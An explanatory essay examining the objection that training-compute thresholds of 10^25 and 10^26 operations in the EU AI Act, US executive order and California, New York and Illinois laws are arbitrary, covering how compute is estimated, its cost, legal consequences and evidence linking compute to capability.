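# The objection that training-compute thresholds in AI law are arbitrary

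## What a training-compute threshold is and where the numbers came from

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that places extra duties on the developer of an AI model once the computation used to train it passes a fixed amount. These duties include assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets the amount at 10^25 arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California, New York and Illinois have chosen 10^26, ten times as many, and so has a draft bill in the US House of Representatives, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Critics call these numbers arbitrary.

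### A total and a speed

The models these laws address are very large collections of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters little by little as the model processes its data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding numbers in a format called floating point. Each of these calculations is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations in the whole training process.

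This total is different from a computer's speed, which engineers state in operations per second (FLOP/s), though the two are easy to confuse. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Multiplying that by the number of chips gives the training compute. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's rating corresponds to the car's speed.

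Press reports have more than once presented the thresholds as rates, though they count total operations. In September 2024 ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gave the American threshold as 100 septillion (10^26) "calculations each second". Lawyers have made the same mistake. Quinn Emanuel's client memorandum *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* gives a lower European threshold, the 10^23 operations that help to identify a general-purpose model, as a figure "per second". A modern chip does perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so 10^26 operations in one second would take 250 billion chips, and the law would apply to nobody. A company can reach a total of 10^26 by running 100,000 such chips for a month. Some of the confusion may come from the American order that first used the number, because it also set a separate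 threshold for computing clusters, in operations per second.

### Estimating the total

Developers do not have to count operations one by one. For the large language models that these laws mainly concern, a standard estimate needs only two quantities:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backwards from the model's error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, or four more. In designs that use only some of their parameters for any given token, N is the number in use.

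Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the European threshold and well below the American one. The same formula, 6ND, reproduces an example in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission put a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens at 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Because a developer settles N and D before training begins, it can know fairly well in advance which side of a threshold the model will fall on.

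The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they actually achieved. In another of the Commission's examples, a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s used 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That is about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, roughly half the H100's theoretical maximum with 16-bit numbers. Chips in a training run always lose time waiting for data and for one another.

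Neither method specifies which compute to count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for this. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from broad data. The AI Act also counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that adapts a model to particular uses. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out. They say that it usually came to about 1% of pre-training compute when they wrote in 2024, and that downstream developers fine-tune models so often that recounting each time would be a heavy burden. They add that the exact method is not critical while the compute used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year. That is fair for anyone tracking the trend, but for a developer whose estimate comes to 9.9 × 10^24 operations, the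 method could determine whether the model reaches the Act's threshold of 10^25.

### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of a training run can be estimated from the number of operations, a chip speed and a rental price. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million.

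Other assumptions change the answer, but not by much. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, did the calculation twice in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He first assumed an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed, and then an older A100 at a lower rental price.

| Estimate | Useful operations per second per chip | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
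|---|---|---|---|
| The sum above | 4 × 10^14 | $2.00 | $139 million |
| Clark, H100 | 8 × 10^14 | $2.00 | $69 million |
| Clark, A100 | 1.9 × 10^14 | $0.80 | $119 million |
| Heim and Koessler, H100 | about 7 × 10^14 (implied) | $1.80 | $70 million |

These are 2024 prices for a single training run in which nothing goes wrong. Clark adds 50% for bugs and cluster failures, which brings his H100 figure to $104 million. None of the figures includes salaries or the experiments before the final run. The gap between the first two rows comes only from the number format. Multiplying 8-bit numbers costs less than multiplying 16-bit numbers, but each multiplication counts as one operation.

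On the same assumptions, 10^25 operations would cost a tenth as much, or $7 million to $14 million. The European Commission gives a higher figure in its questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. It puts the cost of reaching the threshold at "tens of millions of Euros", relying on estimates by the research institute Epoch AI.

Critics call the threshold a price tag because, for a given chip at a given rent, the cost of a training run is proportional to the number of operations. Some legislation has used both measures. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and New York's act had a similar cost floor until amendments removed it in March 2026. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, list the link to cost as an advantage, since a rule that follows cost spares start-ups and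 university laboratories. But the cost of a given amount of computation falls over time. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, a run that cost $140 million in 2024 would cost about half as much two years later.

### How 10^26 entered the law

The figure was in print before any government used it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed safety rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The contributors came from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted to regulate models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, and to do so before training, when there is still time to take precautions. Defining which models to cover was difficult because nobody had a rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would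 be dangerous, and a test of the finished model comes too late for rules about how to build it.

An appendix to Anderljung and colleagues' paper considers ways to decide which models to regulate. One option was to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than a set amount of computation, "for example" 10^26 FLOP. They argued that more training compute had gone along with broader and deeper capabilities, so it probably also went along with a greater chance of dangerous ones. Compute was also a simple, objective measure, and a developer who could afford that much of it could afford to comply. Another option was to take the most capable models already shown to be safe as a baseline and regulate only models that went beyond them. But a new model might differ from a safe one in its data or algorithms in ways a regulator could not easily interpret. Anderljung and colleagues found none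 of the approaches fully satisfying and made no definite recommendation.

The number's second use gets less attention. The paper argued that any definition would probably cover too many models, so the law should clearly exempt those with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, and that a blanket exemption below "(say)" 10^26 FLOP could be a start. A footnote estimated that the compute alone for a model at that level would cost nearly $100 million or more. Used this way, the figure marks which models regulators can safely ignore, without implying that models just above it are dangerous. The paper also said that no broadly capable model up to that date appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which makes it natural to set the line above all existing models.

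On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to notify the government of models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to the Center for Data Innovation, no model on the market had crossed the general threshold when the order was signed, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first to cross it in February 2025. Heim and Koessler read the order as aimed at future models. The numbers were also provisional, since the order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly.

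President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, before that first crossing, but the number remained in the state laws. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, used the number for the same reason as the exemption. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, defended 10^26 in a letter quoted by ABC News, calling it a clear way to leave out models that current evidence showed to be incapable of critical harm.

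### How the EU chose 10^25

The European threshold appeared late in the negotiations over the AI Act. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (7 December 2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv on a compromise text from the final talks between Parliament and member states. That text would automatically classify a model as "systemic" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

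The Act targets models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and the European Commission explains the threshold as a way to capture them. The Americans had set their threshold above every existing model, while the Europeans set theirs within the range of the leading ones. According to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a press report of a Commission briefing after the deal, the Commission suggested that negotiators picked the figure to capture the frontier models of the day, but said they never discussed whether it would cover GPT-4 or Gemini, then the leading models of OpenAI and Google.

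Others who did check disagreed. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) thought the threshold was too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two others exceeded it. Less than four months later, Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, because many had already spent $10 million on a training run.

### What the record explains

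The reasons for using compute as the measure are better documented than the reasons for the specific thresholds. Anderljung and colleagues gave reasons for counting compute, and the Commission has said which models it wanted to cover, but neither offers a measurement that ties a particular danger to 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The same number appears in a July 2023 paper and an order issued that October, which suggests borrowing, but there is no proof of how it got from one to the other. The Center for Data Innovation's claim that there is "no strong technical basis" for the definitions is well supported as a criticism of the values.

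The choice of round numbers is easier to explain. The training compute of leading models grows fourfold a year, so it increases tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have looked more carefully chosen, but leading models would have passed it almost as quickly.

### The charges and the reply

Some critics accept the use of fixed numbers. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), for example, agrees that developers need a clear line and questions only whether training compute is the right thing to measure. The objections fall into four groups.

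The most basic objection is that training compute measures how much computation went into a model and is a weak indicator of how dangerous it is. The computer scientist Sara Hooker found "no clear scientific support" for using it as a proxy for risk. A second objection is that a threshold misses small models, which can acquire worrying capabilities through better methods or by learning from a larger model's outputs. It also catches large models that pose no threat, and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what happens if 10^26 is the size of model it takes to cure cancer. Finally, the numbers quickly become outdated. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that they may soon be a poor proxy for risk, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months.

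Defenders such as Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, but argue that a threshold is only a first screen to identify models that deserve closer and more expensive scrutiny.

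## What the laws say and what crossing the line sets off

Whether a compute threshold works as a first screen depends on the legal consequences of crossing it. In the European Union, crossing it creates a presumption that the developer can contest. In California, New York and Illinois, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the developer of a model above it has nothing to contest. President Biden's order, the earliest of the five, mainly used its threshold to collect information.

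### Executive Order 14110

The order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes. A model trained with 10^24 operations was therefore covered if its training data was mainly DNA sequences, but not if it was mainly web pages. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning or the generation of synthetic data counted toward the total, and it had no second condition, such as a minimum revenue.

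Companies above either line had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They did not need permission to train or release a model.

Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes two related provisions. The first required owners of a computing cluster to report it if its machines were in a single data centre, had 100-gigabit-per-second links and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That is the rated speed of about 100,000 H100 chips, which at full speed would complete 10^26 operations in under 12 days. The second, on models that could help with malicious cyber activity, applied the 10^26 figure only to training in one such data centre, so the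 same run spread over several sites would not have been covered.

Until the order was revoked in January 2025, the Secretary of Commerce could change the numbers without going back to Congress. President Trump's later order on frontier models is voluntary and contains no compute figure. According to the legal news service Mondaq, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers.

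### The EU AI Act

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets the threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10^25. A lower threshold, 10^23, comes from the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines providers general purpose AI models*, a model counts as general-purpose AI if its training compute exceeded that lower figure and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

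The EU AI Act assesses systemic risk by comparing a model with others. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it equals or surpasses the leading models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities. It sets no minimum revenue, so the presumption applies to a start-up's model as well as Google's.

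The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that the notification must include the compute estimate and the method behind it. Since developers can estimate the total before training, they may have to notify the Commission before the model exists.

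Along with the notification, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Center for Data Innovation describes this as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the systemic-risk class if the Commission rejects the argument. This rebuttal partly answers the charge that thresholds catch harmless large models. It helps a developer whose expensive model turned out mediocre, but much less so one whose model equals the leaders and has harmed nobody.

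The Commission can also classify a model that used less than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It uses criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market. The Act presumes a high market impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. In principle, this power covers small but capable models, but it can only be used after someone notices the model.

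All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some relief for open-source models. For a systemic-risk model the open-source relief disappears and the developer must also:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them
- secure the model and its infrastructure against intruders.

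Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million. PPC Land reports that the Commission's full enforcement powers take effect in August 2026.

The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. Article 51(3), which Harned quotes, requires it to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission had not done so by autumn 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, published on 12 October, still listed thresholds of 10^25 for the EU and 10^26 for California and New York.

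It is harder to tell whether anyone has used the rebuttal. The Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 comparison describes the right to rebut and the power to amend but gives no example of either being used, and it mentions no designation. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, and a designation should appear there. A successful rebuttal would keep a model off that list, so outsiders could easily miss it.

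### California's SB 53

California's act took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as any foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model has broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses, so a weather model does not qualify, however much computation went into it. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification.

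The second condition is revenue. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or begins to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the act's burden falls on this group.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | A safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
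| Incidents | A report to the state within 15 days; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No extra duty |
| Internal use of models | No duty | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months |
| Employees | No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers; notice of their rights | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
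| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic transparency report gives the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of this concerns danger. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. Each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in the framework, and the state can fine it for not following the framework. The act does not prohibit the release of any model.

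The act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the act, though its employees can still sue over retaliation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists internal reporting mechanisms among the duties of all frontier developers, but the statute requires an anonymous reporting channel only from large ones.

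A company in this lighter category, such as a well-funded start-up whose sales have yet to grow, can spend $100 million on a training run while earning less than $500 million a year. If its revenue passes $500 million one year, it could move into the heavier category the following January without training anything new.

Only the Legislature can change the compute threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour a measure like compute over one that depends on tests of a finished model. The Legislature also accepts one of the critics' points in the act's findings, which say that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier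 "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it on 19 December and signed a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

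New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold, counting rule and revenue test as California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scopes of the two laws as identical apart from a few qualifiers. The New York law requires a model to have some connection with the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

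As in California, some duties apply to all frontier developers and others only to large ones. New York adds some duties but omits the whistleblower rules. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years, and it must pay a share of the scheme's running costs. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day. This requirement is closer to a licence than anything in California's act, but the statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its major owners and its contacts. A large developer that breaches the main duties faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first breach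 and up to $3 million for later ones.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements. From 2028, it must report each year and recommend any changes to the act. The act does not expressly give the office power to change the 10^26 threshold.

### Illinois SB 315

Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Its definitions use the same 10^26 threshold, counting rule and $500 million test, and its 72-hour deadline for incident reports matches New York's. From 1 January 2027, large developers must have a current disclosure statement and renew it every year. A year later, they must also start publishing a safety framework.

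Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and examines the company's internal controls. The audit tests compliance with the act, and the auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass.

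The version of the Illinois bill that passed the state Senate sets the same penalties as New York: up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, plus $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement. The state's emergency management agency will recommend updates in yearly reports from 2029, but changing the compute threshold requires a new law.

### What enters the count

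The same training history can produce different totals under these laws. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, counting only pre-training would put the model below the American threshold. All three state laws count both phases, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model.

Synthetic data raises a similar problem in Europe, where the operations used to generate it count toward the total, PPC Land reports. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 2.4 × 10^24 operations to write 3 trillion tokens. If a developer then uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train a new model on that text, the European total is 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. The state laws do not mention synthetic data. Lawyers could argue that generating it is part of the "original training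 run", but the wording is unclear.

California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune another firm's frontier model has not itself used that much, even though the finished model's training took more than 10^26 operations in total. Illinois's shorter definition omits the phrase about what the person has used, but it probably means the same. Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

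The laws differ most on distillation, which is training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Harned saw a possible way round the European threshold. A company could train a large teacher that it never offered in the EU, then sell a student there that took less than 10^25 operations of its own. The guidelines now make that harder, because the count for a distilled model includes the original model's compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The article gives the result only for the general-purpose test at 10^23, but the same method at 10^25 would put a student over the threshold whenever its teacher was. In the American states, only modifications to a preceding model count. A new student trained on a teacher's answers doesn't clearly fit that description, so its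 total probably starts from zero.

Some systems have no obvious total for training compute. Harned cites researchers who combined six openly available models into one system, which outperformed GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat quality. Each of the six was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Under the laws he examined, it is unclear whether a regulator should add those operations together and who would count as the developer.

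### How drafting moves a model across the line

The Commission's 2025 draft guidelines proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations for general-purpose models, and the final version raised it tenfold, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission's own example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 7.5 × 10^22 operations, falls between the two figures. After a few months of consultation, such a model was no longer presumed to be general-purpose, even though nothing about it had changed.

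New York's amendments had a larger effect. As first passed by the legislature, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations *and* its compute cost exceeded $100 million. The developer had to calculate the cost of the final training run from average US cloud prices when training began. At $2 per chip-hour, with each chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have cost about $153 million, and the law would have applied. If the developer had doubled the speed by using 8-bit arithmetic, the same number of operations would have cost about $76 million, and the law would not have applied. Falling prices would also have exempted later models of the same size. The amendments removed the cost test, which made the law's scope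 wider and easier to predict.

The amended act also drops a clause on distillation, which narrows its scope. The original act treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its own compute cost more than $5 million, which buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations at the slower chip speed. A distilled model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, at a cost of about $11 million, would have qualified. Under the amended act, it has less than a tenth of the compute required. The European count would include the teacher model's operations, which would probably put the distilled model above 10^25.

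The lost clause covered less than it seems to, because the original duties applied only to "large developers", companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The clause mattered for the leading companies' own smaller models, but a start-up that distilled a competitor's model for $11 million would have been exempt under either version.

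These cases support part of the objection that the thresholds are arbitrary. How a law counts compute can matter as much as the number it sets, and legislators have changed both without any new finding about which models are dangerous. This objection is weaker against the European rule, because a developer can contest the result and the Commission can also apply the rule to models below the threshold.

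### How heavy the consequences are

The EU's law places the heaviest burden on a large company. It requires the company to mitigate risks as well as describe them, and its fines rise with turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million in Europe, compared with $3 million for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois. Illinois comes next because it requires an annual audit. New York follows, with its disclosure statement and short reporting deadline, and then California. The Biden order was the lightest because it required only reporting.

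New York's original act prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the penalties by 90%, but kept the training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

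The three states impose almost the same duties on a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue. It must publish the basic report and report incidents, but it faces no civil penalty for failing to do either. California and Illinois also require it to follow whistleblower rules, which New York's act does not contain. The EU Act's duties apply to it in full, although that Act's compute threshold is a tenth of the states'.

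| Law, heaviest first | Number | What counts | Second condition | What crossing sets off | Maximum fine | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 (presumption) | All training, including fine-tuning and synthetic data; the original model's compute if distilled | None; the developer may rebut, and the Commission may designate models below the line | Notification in two weeks; evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission, by delegated act |
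| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, material modifications | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | New York's duties, plus whistleblower rules and a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The legislature |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | As in Illinois | As in Illinois | California's duties without the whistleblower rules, plus a disclosure statement and a 72-hour incident deadline | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The legislature |
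| California SB 53 | 10^26 | As in Illinois | As in Illinois | Transparency and incident reports, whistleblower rules; for large developers, a safety framework and risk summaries | $1 million per violation | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Not specified | None | Reports on training plans, security and test results | None set by the order | The Secretary of Commerce |

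## Whether training compute measures danger or only cost

A legal duty that begins at 10^25 or 10^26 operations makes sense only if models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous. Nobody has measured that relationship directly. The argument for it is that more training compute makes a model more capable in general, and a more capable model is more likely to be good at dangerous tasks, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A model that is good at them creates a risk if the wrong people can get access to it and its safeguards fail to stop them.

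Each step loses some information. If, for illustration, the correlation were 0.8 at each of the three steps, and compute affected risk only through them, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler defend the use of compute but call it a crude indicator of risk, because their version of the chain also has three imperfect correlations.

### Compute and general capability

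A language model trains by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how far off its predictions are. Scaling laws are the regular curves that researchers have found between loss and training compute. In a simple form:

L = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to earlier training runs. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. A developer can therefore use small runs to predict the loss of a large one.

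A regulator cares about what a model can do, though, and loss is only loosely related to that. Hooker (2024) makes this a large part of her case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, which she wrote while leading the non-profit research division of the AI company Cohere. She argued that scaling laws reliably predict only loss. Code generation has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically, and researchers often fit scaling curves to fewer than 100 models. Heim and Koessler accept part of this argument, noting that on some tasks larger models did worse until still larger ones did better, and that an ability can seem to appear suddenly when a test gives credit only for an exactly right answer.

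Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B did the same to BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also tracked the best daily score by a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Over two years the average of these scores rose from about 39% to 77%, and more and more large models scored below the best small one.

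These comparisons sort models by number of parameters, but the laws' thresholds are set in training operations. By the formula C = 6ND, a model with 8 billion parameters uses as much training compute as one with 180 billion if it trains on 22.5 times as much text. So a small model that beats a large one may not have used less compute.

Hooker's explanation for the gains is harder to dismiss. She credits cleaner data, instruction training, and techniques that let a model look up documents, use tools or reason in steps. Many of these add little or nothing to training compute. Heim and Koessler agree that improvements after pre-training can help as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

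They reply to Hooker that a filter needs only a rough correlation. With the same methods, less compute still means less capability, so a developer can't escape the law by cutting compute without making its model worse. Regulators can allow for later improvements when they set the threshold, and test the improved model afterwards. But a factor of 5 to 20 is about the size of the gap between the European and American thresholds, so this is a large concession for models near a threshold.

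### Measurements since 2024

Better data came from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, who compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used estimates of training compute in place of parameter counts, and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Their equation was:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

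The left side is the log-odds of the model's score, y. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others. The remainder captures differences in performance between models from the same company and period at equal compute. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2 and would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

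How much of the variation in scores compute explains depends on which models one compares. Across all 809 models, it explained 32%. For frontier models, Mertens and colleagues give a figure of 80–90%, which supporters of thresholds could fairly quote. That figure comes from breaking down the scores of the best early model, Llama 2 70B, and the best late one, GPT-4.5. The training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, and compute outweighs all other factors across a range that wide.

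A threshold has to sort models within a much narrower range, where compute is a worse guide. After allowing for date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. An efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 operations, well below even the European threshold, could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 10^26. On a mathematics test the spread was 186-fold. Specialisation may explain some of this, since a model tuned for one purpose can do badly on a general exam, but a legal threshold based on operations doesn't account for specialisation either.

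Epoch AI also reports that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that models trained with more compute scored higher on two benchmarks, and that newer models beat older ones at equal compute. His comparison leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. The public evidence is thus weakest for the models that the laws most concern.

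GPT-5 is the best-known exception among leading models. OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each new generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 broke this pattern and very likely used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, though the exact totals are uncertain. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

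The reason is how OpenAI divided compute between pre-training and later training. Until recently, most developers put about 100 times as much compute into pre-training as into the training that follows it. Around September 2024, new methods for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, made the later training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6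 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

One reversal, with GPT-5 outperforming GPT-4.5 on less training compute, does not break the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to apply GPT-5's training methods at a larger scale. The reversal also matters for a legal threshold only if the threshold falls between the amounts of compute the two models used. But GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, while the compute of the largest models grew about fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the period. Some of the largest, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform rivals' best models. A threshold in those years would have picked out some models mainly because of their size.

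### General ability and dangerous ability

Very few studies relate training compute directly to tests of dangerous abilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) addressed the subject in *Safetywashing* while investigating whether tests that developers present as measures of safety really measure general capability. They combined 12 general tests into a capability score for each of 26 chat models and collected compute estimates for 21 of them. They then checked how closely the models' rankings by capability and by compute matched their rankings on various safety tests.

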